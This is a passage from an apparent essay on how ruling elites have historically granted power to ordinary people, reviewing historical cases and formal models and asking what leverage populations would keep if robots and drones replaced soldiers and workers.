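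Isagoras called in an ally of his own, Cleomenes, a king of Sparta. Cleisthenes fled, and Cleomenes arrived with a small force, banished 700 families and tried to replace the city's council with 300 of Isagoras's supporters. The council refused to dissolve, and a crowd besieged the Spartans on the Acropolis. On the third day Cleomenes agreed to leave. Cleisthenes came home and reorganized the citizens into ten new tribes, each of which sent fifty men to a new council. Women, slaves and foreigners still had no vote.

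Cleisthenes had lacked supporters within the elite and any force that could face the Spartans. The people gave him numbers and fighters. They also won the siege while he was abroad, which probably made it hard for him to break his promise. Two years later, Athens defeated two of its neighbors in a single day. Herodotus thought the Athenians won because men who had shirked when fighting for a tyrant now fought hard for themselves.

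### Kings and towns against the barons

Adam Smith described a slower bargain in Book III of *The Wealth of Nations* (1776). Medieval kings let many towns collect their own taxes in return for a fixed yearly payment, and allowed them to elect magistrates, build walls and run their own militias. Smith found this puzzling because the kings were giving up the revenue most likely to increase as trade grew.

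Adam Smith thought kings let towns govern and defend themselves because kings and townspeople had the same enemy, the great lords. The lords plundered the towns and defied the king, who was too weak to protect anyone from them. Townspeople who could defend themselves would weaken the lords at no cost to him. Smith noticed that the kings on the worst terms with their barons, such as John of England, seemed to be the most generous to towns. In France, advisers proposed that the future Louis VI set up town councils whose militias would march to help him. Kings needed soldiers and money that the lords did not control, and the towns could supply both. Once towns were rich and walled, a king could hardly tax them further without their consent, so he invited them to send deputies to the national assembly.

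Towns were less loyal allies than Smith's account suggests. On May 9, 1215, King John of England gave London the right to elect its mayor every year. Eight days later, Londoners opened the gates to the barons who were rebelling against him, and in June he had to accept Magna Carta. Kings also tended to favor town self-government when it weakened somebody else. In 1137 Louis VII of France suppressed an attempt at self-government in Orléans, which belonged to him.

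A king might also gain from sharing power because people work harder when he cannot seize what they earn. Egorov and Sonin (2026), in *The Political Economics of Non-democracy*, explain that he may then get a smaller share of a larger total. They also explain why he might refuse. Suppose a king gets 10 a year from ruling alone, 12 if the middle class has a limited say, and 5 in a full democracy. The middle class would use its limited say to introduce full democracy the next year, so reform would give the king 12 for one year and 5 every year after that. Unless he cares very little about the future, he will keep ruling alone, even though both sides would be better off if the reform stayed limited. Medieval kings may have been willing to empower towns partly because townspeople were too few to take over the whole kingdom.

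The bargain lapsed in France when its kings no longer needed it. They had a permanent army and regular taxes to pay for it, and they did not summon the national assembly between 1614 and 1789.

### The British parties in 1867

In the early 1860s the leaders of Britain's two main parties cooperated to keep workers from voting. According to Acemoglu and Robinson's *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), the Liberal prime minister Lord Palmerston and the Conservative leader Lord Derby colluded from 1859 to 1865 to keep Parliament from debating the right to vote. Palmerston died in 1865, and the next year his successor proposed a modest extension of that right, which the Conservatives defeated with the help of right-wing Liberals.

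Derby then formed a government with only 290 seats to the opposition's 360. Benjamin Disraeli, who led it in the House of Commons, first proposed an even smaller reform but could not get a majority for it. He then accepted one radical amendment after another, and the law that passed in 1867 went further than the Liberal bill he had helped to defeat. The electorate grew from 1.4 million to 2.52 million, and workers became the majority of voters in every urban constituency.

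Disraeli lacked a majority in Parliament. Radical members gave him the votes he needed immediately, and he could hope that grateful workers would give his party a majority at the next election. Some historians therefore see the 1867 reform as a bid for votes. Acemoglu and Robinson disagree, because the reform increased the number of voters by 145% in the towns but only 45% in the counties, where the Conservatives were strongest, and the party lost the election of 1868. They think both parties expected popular pressure to force some reform, and each wanted to write it on its own terms. Crowds had rioted in London's Hyde Park in July 1866. In May 1867 a huge crowd met there in defiance of a government ban, and eleven days later Disraeli accepted the amendment that added the most voters.

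Disraeli may have been seeking votes even though the Conservatives lost the 1868 election, since politicians often miscalculate, and the party did win a majority in 1874. Pressure from street protests probably best explains why Parliament passed a reform at all, while competition between the parties probably best explains why the reform was so radical.

### Fear of revolution

Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) explain why an elite that fears a revolt may not be able to keep power just by buying people off. People know the payments will stop once the danger has passed, but a vote lets them keep taxing the rich afterwards.

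Suppose poor people earn $y$ a year, and the most the elite can transfer to them in a year is $T$. A revolution is possible in any given year with probability $q$, and the elite pays only in those years. If people value each year's income at $\beta$ times that of the year before, the promise is worth the same to them, when a revolution is possible, as a steady yearly income of

$$y+T-\beta(1-q)T.$$

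In a democracy the poor majority sets the taxes, so poor people get $y+T$ every year. Let $y$ be 10, $T$ be 5 and $\beta$ be 0.9, and let a revolution be worth 12 a year to the poor. If revolution is possible in half of all years, the elite's payments are worth 12.75, so people accept them and the elite keeps power. If it is possible only once in fifty years, the payments are worth about 10.6, and people will revolt unless they get the vote, which is worth 15. For threats of intermediate frequency the outcome is less clear, because people who expect to win the vote in the next crisis might accept a payment in this one. (Acemoglu and Robinson posted a correction to their article in 2018.)

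The theory predicts, surprisingly, that a strong, permanent workers' movement makes democracy less likely, because it can force the elite to keep paying. This fits Germany, which had Europe's largest socialist party in the late nineteenth century and introduced public insurance for workers decades before it became a real democracy. Unions and socialist parties were weaker in Britain and France, where more men gained an effective vote. The theory also fits what some politicians said. Lord Grey, the prime minister who introduced Britain's 1832 reform, told Parliament that the principle of the reform was "to prevent the necessity of revolution".

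In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, any attempted revolution succeeds, and nobody can take the vote away once it has been granted. The first assumption gives the poor a great deal of military power. Ben Garfinkel used their work to argue that automation could reverse the spread of democracy.

### A divided elite that nobody threatens

*Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?* (Lizzeri and Persico, 2004) shows that an elite might extend the vote even to people who pose no threat to it. The paper's explanation starts from corruption in small electorates, where politicians can win by buying off individual voters.

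Suppose a country has 100 people with \$1 each, and only 50 of them can vote. Sewers would cost the whole \$100 but would be worth \$3 to each person. One party promises to build them. The other promises to tax everyone and share the \$100 among 33 of the voters, who would get \$3.03 each. Those 33 vote for the second party, so it wins with 66% of the vote, the sewers aren't built, and the other 17 voters lose their dollar.

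If all 100 people could vote, the same bribe would win only 33% of the vote. Both parties would then promise sewers. The 17 original voters who got no bribes would gain \$3 each, and the 33 who did would lose only three cents. In Lizzeri and Persico's full model the gains are less evenly spread, but a majority of the elite still favors reform if the public project is valuable enough. If there is no such project, the whole elite opposes reform, because new voters would only take a share of the same money.

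British cities badly needed public works. In the 1830s life expectancy in the large provincial cities was 29 years, and cholera and typhoid could spread from poor districts to rich ones. Local governments, which built most of the sewers and paved roads, accounted for 17% of public spending in 1790 and 41% in 1890. Meanwhile, spending on poor relief fell from 2% of national output in 1820 to less than 1% for most of the rest of the century.

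These figures fit a theory of public works better than one in which the poor vote to take money from the rich. Acemoglu and Robinson can point to taxes, which rose from about 8% of national output in 1867 to almost 19% in 1927, but much of that increase came a generation or more after the reform. Lizzeri and Persico acknowledge that the law also gave unions new rights after 1867, which probably raised wages. They present their theory as an addition to the explanation based on the threat of revolution, since both causes could have contributed.

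By design, their model leaves out the motive that historians attribute to Disraeli, because it assumes that new voters favor neither party. In the model, people excluded from voting form a coalition with those members of the elite whom politicians have stopped bribing.

### Soldiers who have to want to fight

*War and Endogenous Democracy* (Ticchi and Vindigni, 2008) gives the only one of these explanations that begins with rivalry between states. A country that relies on a mass army of conscripts will lose if the conscripts do not try hard, and officers cannot watch every soldier. The elite therefore has to promise the soldiers a reward that they believe they will get, such as pensions or land.

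The elite has a reason to keep its promises to soldiers if another war is likely, because soldiers it has cheated will not fight the next one. After many years of peace, it may decide that the rewards are no longer worth the expense. Giving people the vote solves this problem, because voters then decide what the soldiers get. The elite can promise the vote during a war and grant it soon afterwards, when another war still seems likely and breaking the promise would be dangerous.

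Ticchi and Vindigni conclude that elites extend the vote when the foreign threat is moderate. An elite that would lose little in a defeat offers its soldiers nothing. If a defeat would be catastrophic, the elite never dares to cheat its soldiers, so they believe its promises of money and it can keep political power. Between these extremes, the elite wants to win but its soldiers don't believe its promises of money, so it may have to share power, but only if fighting is burdensome enough that they demand a large reward.

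They point out that many countries introduced universal suffrage during or just after the world wars. Britain mobilized 6.2 million men in the First World War, about 13% of its population, and removed the last property restrictions on men's voting in 1918. But their list also includes Denmark, Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands, which all stayed neutral in that war. For Sweden, Acemoglu and Robinson give more weight to workers' protests and to the revolutions in Russia and Germany, which frightened the upper classes.

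### What the statistical tests found

Testing whether fear of revolution causes voting reform is hard, because the same unrest might both frighten the elite and make people demand votes. In *Workers of the World, Unite!*, Aidt and Jensen (2014) therefore measured revolutionary events in neighboring countries, which a government could not have caused by its own voting policy. In two samples of European countries from 1820 to 1938, they found robust evidence that these events made reform more likely, and some evidence that war did too.

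Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* estimates that a revolution abroad raised the odds of reform by 75%, and by more between countries that were close together or shared a language. If a country had a 2% chance of reform in an ordinary year, a revolution next door would raise it to about 3.4%. The study's weakness is that revolutions spread ideas as well as fear, so a revolution in Paris might have persuaded a minister in Brussels rather than frightened him. An earlier version of the study found little support for the theory that countries democratize because they modernize.

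In *Conquered or Granted?*, Adam Przeworski used worldwide data from the beginning of representative institutions onward and concluded that elites gave poorer classes the vote in response to the threat of revolution, but that women won it mainly because parties were competing for votes. This competition over women's suffrage is perhaps the clearest evidence that people can gain a share of power without threatening anyone, although women's organizations also campaigned for decades, sometimes violently. Ticchi and Vindigni suggest that elites were also repaying women for their work in wartime factories.

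Rulers do not always calculate as well as these theories suppose. Daniel Treisman examined every transition to democracy since 1800. According to Egorov and Sonin's summary, he found that rulers' mistakes explained more than two-thirds of them. Some rulers called elections they wrongly expected to win or started wars they lost.

### Mass armies and guns without democracy

If mass armies made democracy necessary, the technology that made those armies possible should matter as much as any political idea. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2012) studies the armies of thirteen great powers from 1600 to 2000. It argues that railroads made mass armies possible in the nineteenth century, because trains could transport and supply far more soldiers, and that precise long-range weapons made such armies less attractive in the late twentieth century. It finds little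 evidence that the French Revolution was a turning point in army size, despite its mass conscription.

Many autocrats have used mass armies. After Napoleon defeated Prussia in 1806, its king freed the serfs, and in 1814 he required all men to serve five years in the regular army and its reserve and fourteen in the militia. Prussia's elite still controlled politics a century later, through a system that gave richer men's votes more weight. Ticchi and Vindigni attribute this to Prussia's exposed position in the middle of Europe, which made the danger so great that soldiers could trust promises of social reform. This is plausible, but nobody can say in advance which threats are moderate and which are extreme, so the theory can explain too many outcomes after the fact.

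Other rulers relied more on force. Napoleon conscripted a huge army while ruling as emperor, and *Drafting the Great Army* (Rouanet and Piano, 2023) describes how widely Frenchmen evaded his draft. The Soviet Union mobilized more than thirty million people in the Second World War, and Stalin gave them no more political power afterwards. Qin rewarded its peasant soldiers with land and titles for killing enemies, and they helped create one of history's harshest empires. A ruler who needs his soldiers has to motivate them, but he can often do it with fear, patriotism or pay.

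Zwittlinger argues in *Democracy in the Trenches* that a history of war makes a transition to democracy less likely. This fits the view that people come to support democracy when they can take their survival for granted.

The spread of guns also does not reliably predict who gets power. European armies were using handguns in large numbers by the 1520s, so Noah Smith's example of a farmer shooting a noble should have been possible long before modern democracy. In 1525 the princes' armies crushed a vast peasant revolt in Germany. Over the next two centuries, kings hired professional armies and many parliaments lost their power. The political scientist Brian Downing argues that the cost of the wars these armies fought destroyed the old representative institutions of continental Europe. In Japan, commoners with guns helped Toyotomi Hideyoshi unite the country, and in 1588 he ordered the peasants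 to hand over their weapons. A weapon that anyone can learn to use gives ordinary people power only if they can keep it and organize to use it together.

States can stop drafting their citizens without taking away their vote, at least for a while. Britain stopped calling up conscripts in 1960 and the United States in 1973, and neither has disenfranchised the people it no longer drafts. But both countries still needed their citizens as workers, taxpayers and police officers, so their experience is weak evidence of how a state would treat people it didn't need for anything.

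### When votes are enough

*The Political Economy of Suffrage Reform* divides theories of the franchise into those in which the elite fears losing everything and those in which it needs other people's contributions to a public project. That division puts Lizzeri and Persico's theory and Ticchi and Vindigni's in the second group, but the two are very different for the people of Arden. Ticchi and Vindigni's elite needs people who can fight, while Lizzeri and Persico's needs only more voters, because a larger electorate is harder to bribe.

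Most of the other explanations also require people to have some military or economic value. An elite fears a revolution only if people could win it or do great damage. Cleisthenes needed men who could besiege the Acropolis, and the medieval kings needed militias and taxes. Only the public-works theory and competition between parties could, in principle, help people who can neither fight nor work. Both require that elections already decide who governs and that part of the elite gains from having more voters.

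In 1867 a British party that won a majority could expect soldiers, judges and tax collectors to obey it, so it was worth competing for new voters. France had given all men the vote after its revolution of 1848, but in 1850 a conservative parliament took it away from 2.8 million of them. The president, Louis Napoleon, wanted to stay in office longer than the constitution allowed. In December 1851 he dissolved the parliament by force, gave the men their votes back, and asked the nation to approve what he had done. About 92% of those who voted said yes, and a year later he became emperor. He had allied with the masses against a rival elite, as Cleisthenes had, but the army obeyed him regardless of how people voted.

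## What other classes could offer an ally once force is automated

Louis Napoleon's voters added little to a victory his army had already won. Rivals who offer ordinary people a share of power are usually in a weaker position than he was, and they need to know the people's marginal contribution, which is how much their help would improve the rival's chance of winning.

Suppose Arden's ten rulers split into two factions, with powers of 3 and 4. The weaker faction would win alone with probability $p$, and with the people's help with probability $p+\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is their marginal contribution. If it promises them a share $s$ of whatever the winner gets, the alliance leaves it better off when

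$$(p+\Delta)(1-s)>p,\qquad\text{which means}\qquad s<\frac{\Delta}{p+\Delta}.$$

If each side's chance of winning is proportional to its power, the weaker faction has a 43% chance alone. People with a power of 2 would raise that to 56%, so the faction could promise them up to 23% of the winnings without lowering its own expected share. People with a power of 0.5 would raise it to only 47%, and promising them 9% would leave the faction worse off than fighting alone.

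### Adding a population to the coalition model

The model by Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin gives a harsher result because the stronger side always wins. A coalition needs more than half of all power, and it lasts only if no group within it could remove the other members and then last itself. They did not study elites facing a population, so the results below are an original calculation from their rules that treats the population as one more player, with power $m$.

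With factions of 4 and 3, the stronger faction has more than half of the total as long as

$$4>\tfrac12(7+m),\qquad\text{which means}\qquad m<1.$$

It then removes the other faction and rules alone, whatever the people do. Once $m$ is above 1, the gap between the factions, no player has a majority. The weaker member of any pair would be its partner's next victim, so all three stay, and the people keep a share of power although nobody has allied with them. (If $m$ were above 7, they would rule alone.)

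If there is also a third faction, with a power of 5, and the people have a power of 2, the total is 14. The factions of 3 and 4 and the people together have 9, which is enough to win, and none of them has a majority of that 9. This is the weakest coalition that can both win and last, so its members shut out the strongest faction. If the people have a power of only 0.5, the same coalition has 7.5, and the faction of 4 could remove its two partners at once. The three factions then rule together without the people.

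| Power of the population | Who rules when the factions have 3, 4 and 5 |
|---|---|
| Less than 1 | The three factions |
| Between 1 and 5 | The two weaker factions and the population |
| Between 5 and 12 | The three factions |
| More than 12 | The population |

(At exactly 2 some coalitions have equal power, which the model doesn't allow, but the result is the same at 1.9 and 2.1.)

The population can therefore lose by being too strong as well as by being too weak. If its power is 6, each of the weaker factions gets a larger share by joining the strongest faction than by joining the population. *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2008) shows that when all players are about equally strong, the number of members in a ruling coalition under majority rule must be in the series 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on. Three elites and an equally strong population make four players,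 so at least one of them must be excluded.

In the model, people could also lose their influence without losing any strength. If factions with powers of 3 and 4 both double their robots, the gap between them grows from 1 to 2. A population with a power of 1.5 could deny the stronger faction a majority before the doubling, but not after it. Parity between elites could therefore help the people they rule, provided the people have some power to contribute, because even a small contribution can then keep either elite from having a majority.

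Fifty million people would find it hard to act as the single player in the model. Some would fight for each faction, and many would stay home and hope that others took the risk. The model also reduces votes, strikes and weapons to one number, and it makes the stronger side certain to win. If luck matters, as in the proportional odds above, even weak people can improve an ally's chances, though they could demand little in return.

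### What people might still supply

Labor is the most obvious contribution, since robots still fail at most physical tasks outside factories. A few workers in the right place can have a large effect, as in late 1978, when strikes by Iranian oil workers cut the country's output by more than two-thirds and helped bring down the shah. But if Arden's machines depended on ten thousand technicians, those technicians would have the bargaining power, and the rulers could pay them well enough to keep them from siding with everybody else.

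People also know things that an army needs, such as who lives in which house and which families hate the government. Cameras and software that reads messages can replace many informers, but they work less well against people who avoid phones and talk in person. A faction looking for its rivals' hidden supporters might therefore still need help from those supporters' neighbors.

People can commit sabotage without having a job or an army. Before 2009, militants in the Niger Delta attacked pipelines and cut a large part of Nigeria's oil output. The government then offered them an amnesty, and roughly 30,000 people enrolled for monthly payments and training. The militants could bargain because their leaders could call off many of the attacks. Scattered saboteurs without leaders can also do damage, but an elite gains nothing by making them an offer if the attacks would continue anyway. The Nigerian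 payments went mostly to fighters and their leaders, and the delta stayed poor.

Legitimacy, the belief that a ruler has a right to rule, matters mainly when held by people who can act on it. A general with human officers needs them to think his orders are lawful. Once robots replace the officers, the public's opinion of him affects fewer of the decisions he depends on. Foreign governments might still care whether he is legitimate, if their own voters do.

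Votes have a related use, even for rulers who think only of force. Two rivals can learn from an election which of them would probably win a civil war, and so avoid fighting it. This works when supporters are also potential soldiers. If robots would decide the war, Arden's factions could learn more by counting robots. They would then respect a vote only out of habit, principle, or fear of what would follow if they stopped.

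People also occupy land that a ruler might want to use. They live near mines, railways and power lines, and in the many towns and countries that supply parts to factories. Unlike the value of their labor, the value of their location does not disappear when machines can do their jobs, but it depends on their being able to stay where they are.

### Whether ruling a country requires consent

Holding a country is usually harder than defeating its army, and some people argue that robots would not change this. An economy produces little for a ruler whose workers refuse to cooperate, and no occupier can guard every bridge. A government that shoots protesters may turn the survivors into insurgents and end up having to occupy its own country. On this view, rulers will always need most people to accept them, however many robots they have.

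The argument is convincing if the ruler wants what people produce, but a ruler who wants only resources needs much less from them. In Noah Smith's *Drones will cause an upheaval of society*, robots guard all the farms and mines as well as the walled enclaves. Angola is a partial precedent. During its civil war, which began in 1975, an American company kept pumping oil in Cabinda province while Cuban soldiers guarded the installations. The oil paid for the government's war, and the government could sell it without the consent of most Angolans. It still needed the Cuban soldiers to guard the installations, but robots could do that work.

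A defender of the argument could answer that hostile neighbors can still cut a railway or poison a well, so the resources are never safe. An American field manual from 2006 treats 20 soldiers per 1,000 inhabitants as the minimum for fighting an insurgency. The evidence for this rule of thumb is weak, but for Arden's fifty million people it gives a million soldiers, Arden's entire army. If robots replaced soldiers one for one, Arden's rulers could hold down a rebellious population only by leaving the border with Borland undefended.

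This gives an elite a reason to want contented subjects even if those subjects never fight or work, because robots that aren't needed to control a quiet region can be used against the rival. But the elite could also solve the problem by building more robot factories. If each robot worked day and night and did the job of three soldiers, a third of a million would be enough, and Arden could keep the rest at the border. Its rulers would weigh buying those robots against governing well.

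They could also remove the people. In February 1944 the Soviet government deported nearly half a million Chechens and Ingush to Central Asia in about a week. It used around 100,000 security troops, or one for every five people deported, and had to trust them to carry out the order. Insurgency would not stop a ruler willing to kill or expel everyone who lives near a mine, so the disagreement is largely about how far rulers would go. Past rulers needed thousands of helpers to do this, some of whom might refuse, while Arden's rulers would need only to agree among themselves.

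### How much fighting still needs people in 2026

Ukraine has automated more of its fighting than almost any other country, mainly because it is short of soldiers. From September to November 2026, its army's drone branch flew 710,564 missions, including 435,700 strikes, according to UNIAN's *Unmanned Systems Forces Set a Record* (2026). The branch reported killing or wounding 50,289 Russian soldiers, while 82 of its own died. It put the average cost at \$1,050 per Russian casualty, falling to \$859 in November.

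In November, this branch claimed 20,025 of the 68,104 Russian losses that Ukraine reported, or nearly a third, according to UA.News' *New Record* (2026). Other Ukrainian units also fly drones. UNIAN reports that drones killed or seriously wounded more than 320,000 soldiers in 2026, which would be about 70% of the 449,404 losses that Ukraine's General Staff had counted by early December. In December 2025, Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, credited unmanned systems with about 60% of all targets hit, according to UNN's *Unmanned systems account for up to 60% of enemy casualties*. All these figures come from Ukraine, which has reasons to exaggerate.

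Ground robots mostly carry supplies and wounded soldiers. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month* reports that they completed 7,511 missions in January 2026 and 25,143 in August. Censor.NET's *UGVs have carried out more than 50,000 evacuation and delivery missions* (2026) reports that the number of units using them rose from 117 to 230 in the first five months of the year. It also reports that units had received 1,028 robots through one official online marketplace, worth 487 million hryvnias, or about \$11,000 each. Censor.NET's *Defence Forces complete over 100,000 missions using ground drones* (2026) reports that by late August the government had signed contracts for more than 22,000 ground robots in 2026, almost twice as many as in all of 2025.

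Robots have also captured positions without infantry. In April, President Volodymyr Zelensky announced the first such capture of the war, and in May, national guardsmen near Kupiansk cleared a fortified Russian position using only drones and ground robots. *Ukraine Ground Robots Build Operational Endurance as Mission Count Surges* (News Anyway, 2026) describes both operations and several reported surrenders by Russian soldiers to robots. In the autumn, Russian drones defeated a larger attempt, in which Ukraine sent 28 armed ground robots at Russian lines without soldiers (Axe, 2026, *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*).

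None of this force is fully automated, because people still make most of the decisions. UNITED24 Media describes the assault robots as remotely operated. A Ukrainian commander told News Anyway that humans provide "judgment, control, and responsibility", though he also said that robots have reduced the number of soldiers needed to coordinate systems. Infantry are also still at the front, though by one officer's account in UNIAN they often observe and leave the killing to drones.

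A fairly small number of people may be enough to fly the drones. The drone branch averaged about 7,800 missions a day in the autumn. If a crew of three could fly ten missions a day, about 2,300 people could fly them all, though many more would have to build, repair and deliver the drones. A ruler who wanted to use such a force at home would have to keep the crews loyal. He could choose them carefully, pay them well and house them far from the crowds they watched, but they could still refuse orders until software took over the controls.

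Armies also lose robots quickly in a war between equals. *More than 3,000 russian UGVs struck by drones* (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, 2026) reports that Ukrainian drones struck more than 3,000 Russian ground robots between the start of the year and mid-September, including more than 500 in August. *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that the count had passed 4,000 by late November. The General Staff's tally was 3,213 for the whole war since 2022, so the two counts must measure different things, perhaps hits and confirmed losses.

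Ukraine says these losses have forced Russia to send soldiers and armored vehicles on supply runs again. If that is right, people still fill in when machines run out, and each additional person contributes more during a long war that destroys robots faster than factories can replace them. An elite would have a reason to keep its population willing to serve if it expected such a war, but not if it expected a war of a few hours.

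### Whether cheap drones arm the weak

A drone that costs a few hundred dollars can destroy a robot that costs \$11,000, which suggests that rebels could make robot policing expensive. There is some evidence for this from Myanmar, where resistance groups converted commercial drones into bombers after the army seized power in 2021. In late 2023, an alliance of ethnic armies used such drones to help overrun many army posts. The rebels lost this advantage when the army acquired large numbers of its own drones, along with jammers, many of them Chinese. The army won back some of the lost towns in 2025.

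Orwell allowed for such an exception to his rule about simple weapons. Drones are simple to fly and fairly simple to assemble, but their motors, batteries and chips come from large factories, many of them in China. According to UNN, Ukrainian intelligence believed in late 2025 that Russia wanted to supply up to half a million small attack drones a month. At that rate, a network of hidden workshops building 5,000 a month would produce one drone for every hundred the state supplied.

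Numbers matter less if the rebels can choose their targets. They can force a compromise without defeating the robot army if they make holding out worse for the rulers than compromising. But the rulers can put their data centers and power plants where few people live, search shipments of electronic parts, and punish a whole district for an attack.

Software may matter more than parts. Jamming can cut the link between a drone and its pilot, so both sides in Ukraine have been trying to build drones that find the target by themselves. If such drones become decisive, power will shift toward whoever has the better models. Rebels could download a months-old open-weight model, which might be good enough to recognize a robot but probably not to hide their messages from the police's newest model.

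Cheap drones have helped Ukraine fight a stronger state, but Ukraine has a tax system, foreign allies, legal factories and a front line that keeps the enemy's police out of its workshops. A population under its own rulers' surveillance has none of these. A rebellious general or a foreign government might provide some of them, but the population's weapons would then depend on how useful that ally found the population.

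### Help from abroad for rebels and protesters

The political scientist Belgin San-Akca writes that outside states have often supported dissidents rather than the governments fighting them. In *The Arsenal of Insurrection* (2018), Grauer and Tierney estimate that an armed group's chance of getting foreign aid rose from about one in five to about four in five over two centuries. Great powers were once the main patrons, but smaller states and then nonstate groups took over much of that role. Grauer and Tierney attribute the change to competition among great powers, the spread of the idea that nations should govern themselves, and globalization.

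These figures overstate how available foreign help is to an unarmed population. Rubin and Malone (2024) point out in *Foreign Sponsorship of Armed Groups and Civil War* that datasets on armed groups have included only those already involved in serious civil war violence. The figures therefore leave out people who were too weak to start a war.

Idean Salehyan, Kristian Gleditsch and David Cunningham found in *Explaining External Support for Insurgent Groups* (2011) that moderately strong rebel groups were the most likely to receive foreign support. A sponsor has little to gain from rebels who cannot hurt its enemy, while very strong rebels may refuse help that comes with conditions. Support was also more likely if the rebels had ethnic or other ties abroad, if the government they were fighting had an international rival, or if another state was helping that government.

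Although the finding about rivals supports the hopeful reply, the finding about strength limits it, because foreign support tends to add to whatever power people already have.

When outside support does come, it can matter a great deal. Byman, Chalk and colleagues (2001), in *Trends in Outside Support for Insurgent Movements*, conclude that state support had a profound effect on many rebel movements after the Cold War, and list safe havens, money, political backing and direct military help as its most useful forms. But if sponsors prefer rebels who are already doing well, some of the apparent effect of aid is due to the rebels' own strength.

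Peaceful movements gain less from outside help. Chenoweth and Stephan (2021), in *The Role of External Support in Nonviolent Campaigns*, collected 25,265 reported incidents of such help in 73 cases, mostly from 2000 to 2013. They found little evidence that it was necessary or sufficient for success. Training before the protests peaked was associated with larger crowds, fewer deaths and more defections from the security forces, but only 109 of the incidents were training, while 82% were financial. Money paid directly to movements was associated with fewer participants, possibly because people trust a movement less when its leaders live on foreign money.

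Foreign aid to armed groups tended to hurt peaceful groups opposing the same government. During the Sudanese protests of 2011 to 2013, neighboring governments gave weapons, money and shelter to armed opponents of Omar al-Bashir, which divided the opposition. Chenoweth and Stephan also stress how much foreign help dictators get. Iran and Russia strengthened Bashar al-Assad's security services when he faced an uprising in Syria, and he stayed in power until 2024.

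Governments have their own reasons for choosing which foreign movements to support. *Into the Fray*, a study of which foreign nonviolent movements states support, argues that even democracies rarely back a movement when doing so would endanger a strategic partnership with the regime it opposes. The United States Institute of Peace, which Congress founded, reviewed thirty years of evidence and judged that outside support was sometimes important but often haphazard.

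Automation would weaken the main way peaceful movements win. Chenoweth and Stephan argue that these movements benefit most from help that increases participation, keeps protesters peaceful, deters crackdowns and leads security forces to defect. A large or brave crowd would not make robots defect. Foreign governments could still try to deter a crackdown, for example by threatening sanctions, but Arden could ignore that threat if its machines produced everything its rulers wanted.

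Foreign backers might also have less use for rebels. States often arm other countries' rebels to avoid risking their own soldiers. Borland could send robots instead, and would then want Arden's people mainly as guides, as spies or to lend it respectability. But if both countries had nuclear weapons, sending an army across the border could start a catastrophic war. Secretly supplying local rebels might still look safer, so nuclear deterrence could preserve some of the people's value to a foreign ally.

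### What happens to weaker allies after a victory

An ally who needs people during a struggle may not need them afterwards. The historian Thucydides describes an extreme case from the fifth century BC. The Spartans asked their helots, a population of serfs, to name those who had served best in war, and promised to free them. About 2,000 men came forward, put on garlands and went round the temples to celebrate. The Spartans then secretly killed them, reasoning that the men most eager for freedom were the most likely to rebel. Some historians doubt the story, but Sparta did have such a motive, because helots who had learned to fight were useful in wars abroad but could also threaten Sparta at home.

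Foreign sponsors can abandon an ally without any victory. In the early 1970s, Iran, the United States and Israel supported a Kurdish revolt in Iraq. In March 1975 Iraq accepted the shah's terms on a disputed border river, he ended his support, and the revolt collapsed within weeks. Syria sheltered the PKK, a Kurdish group fighting Turkey, until Turkey threatened war in 1998. *Trends in Outside Support for Insurgent Movements* says that the loss of Syrian support played a major role in the PKK's collapse, though the group returned to fighting in 2004. Both Iran and Syria had backed the rebels to put pressure on a rival.

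In the coalition model, players foresee betrayals like these. If the factions have power 3 and 4 and the population has 2, the weaker faction could defeat the stronger with the people's help. But it would then hold 3 of the remaining 5 and could remove the people, so they refuse to join. Real people often cannot foresee betrayal, or are desperate enough to risk it. They can protect themselves better if they get their reward before the fighting ends, in a form the ally cannot easily take back. Control of some of the robots would be worth more than a promise of elections.

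The people are safest if their ally would still be in danger without them. Suppose the factions with power 3 and 4 and the population with power 2 have together removed the faction with power 5. If the people's power then falls below 1, the faction with power 4 has a majority and removes both others. The weaker faction therefore has a selfish reason to keep the people armed and organized. It would lose this reason if it could close the gap by building more robots, since it would then spend money but would not have to share power.

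## Several armed centres inside one country

If one man commanded all of Arden's million robots, nobody else in the country could protect the people or offer them anything worth having. If instead ten commanders had a hundred thousand robots each, any of them who tried to take over would have to defeat some of the others or win their support. Rivalry within a single country might then stop an elite from ruling by force, even if foreign rivals did nothing for its people.

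### Dividing weapons and dividing authority

Many rulers have divided their armed forces into separate bodies because they feared their own generals and wanted no single body to be able to seize power alone. Political scientists call this counterbalancing. Ülgül and Demir, who study civil–military relations in Turkey, write that rulers usually do it by setting up secret police, border guards and bodyguards with chains of command separate from the army's.

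The legal separation of powers divides authority but not weapons. When the Supreme Court made President Truman return the steel mills he had seized, it had no troops to enforce its ruling. He obeyed partly because he could not count on other people to defy the Court with him. A presidential guard can stop a column of tanks regardless of the constitution. But it usually answers to the same ruler as the army, so it does little to restrain him, even though it protects him from his generals.

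In the United States, weapons as well as authority are normally divided between the states and the federal government, because each governor commands the state's National Guard units. But the president can take command of those units, as Donald Trump did with California's in June 2025 against the governor's wishes. The weapons stay divided only as long as the law limits when a president may do this and the president obeys it.

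### How a second army prevents coups and provokes them

Quinlivan (1999), in *Coup-proofing*, examined how the rulers of Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria made themselves hard to overthrow. They relied on people with special reasons to be loyal, such as relatives, and built a second army beside the regular one. They also set up internal security agencies, encouraged regular officers to become expert soldiers, and paid generously for the second army and the agencies. These measures reduced their military power. In 1991 an American-led coalition routed Iraq's army within weeks, and Iraqis rose against Saddam Hussein in most of the country's provinces. Enough of his loyal units had survived to crush the uprising, and he ruled for another twelve years.

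A second force can stop a coup by fighting the plotters. It also means they have to let more people into the secret, any of whom may talk. Officers outside the plot may hesitate to join because they don't know which side the other force will take and don't want to be on the losing one.

De Bruin (2018), in *Preventing Coups d'état*, tested these explanations with data on security forces in many countries and sixteen case studies. She found that coup attempts were less likely to succeed against rulers who had counterbalanced, mainly because some soldiers had a reason to resist and less because of difficulty in coordinating. In Turkey in July 2016, for example, police fought the rebel soldiers, who bombed a police special forces base near Ankara. The coup had collapsed by morning, although loyal soldiers and crowds of civilians had also opposed it.

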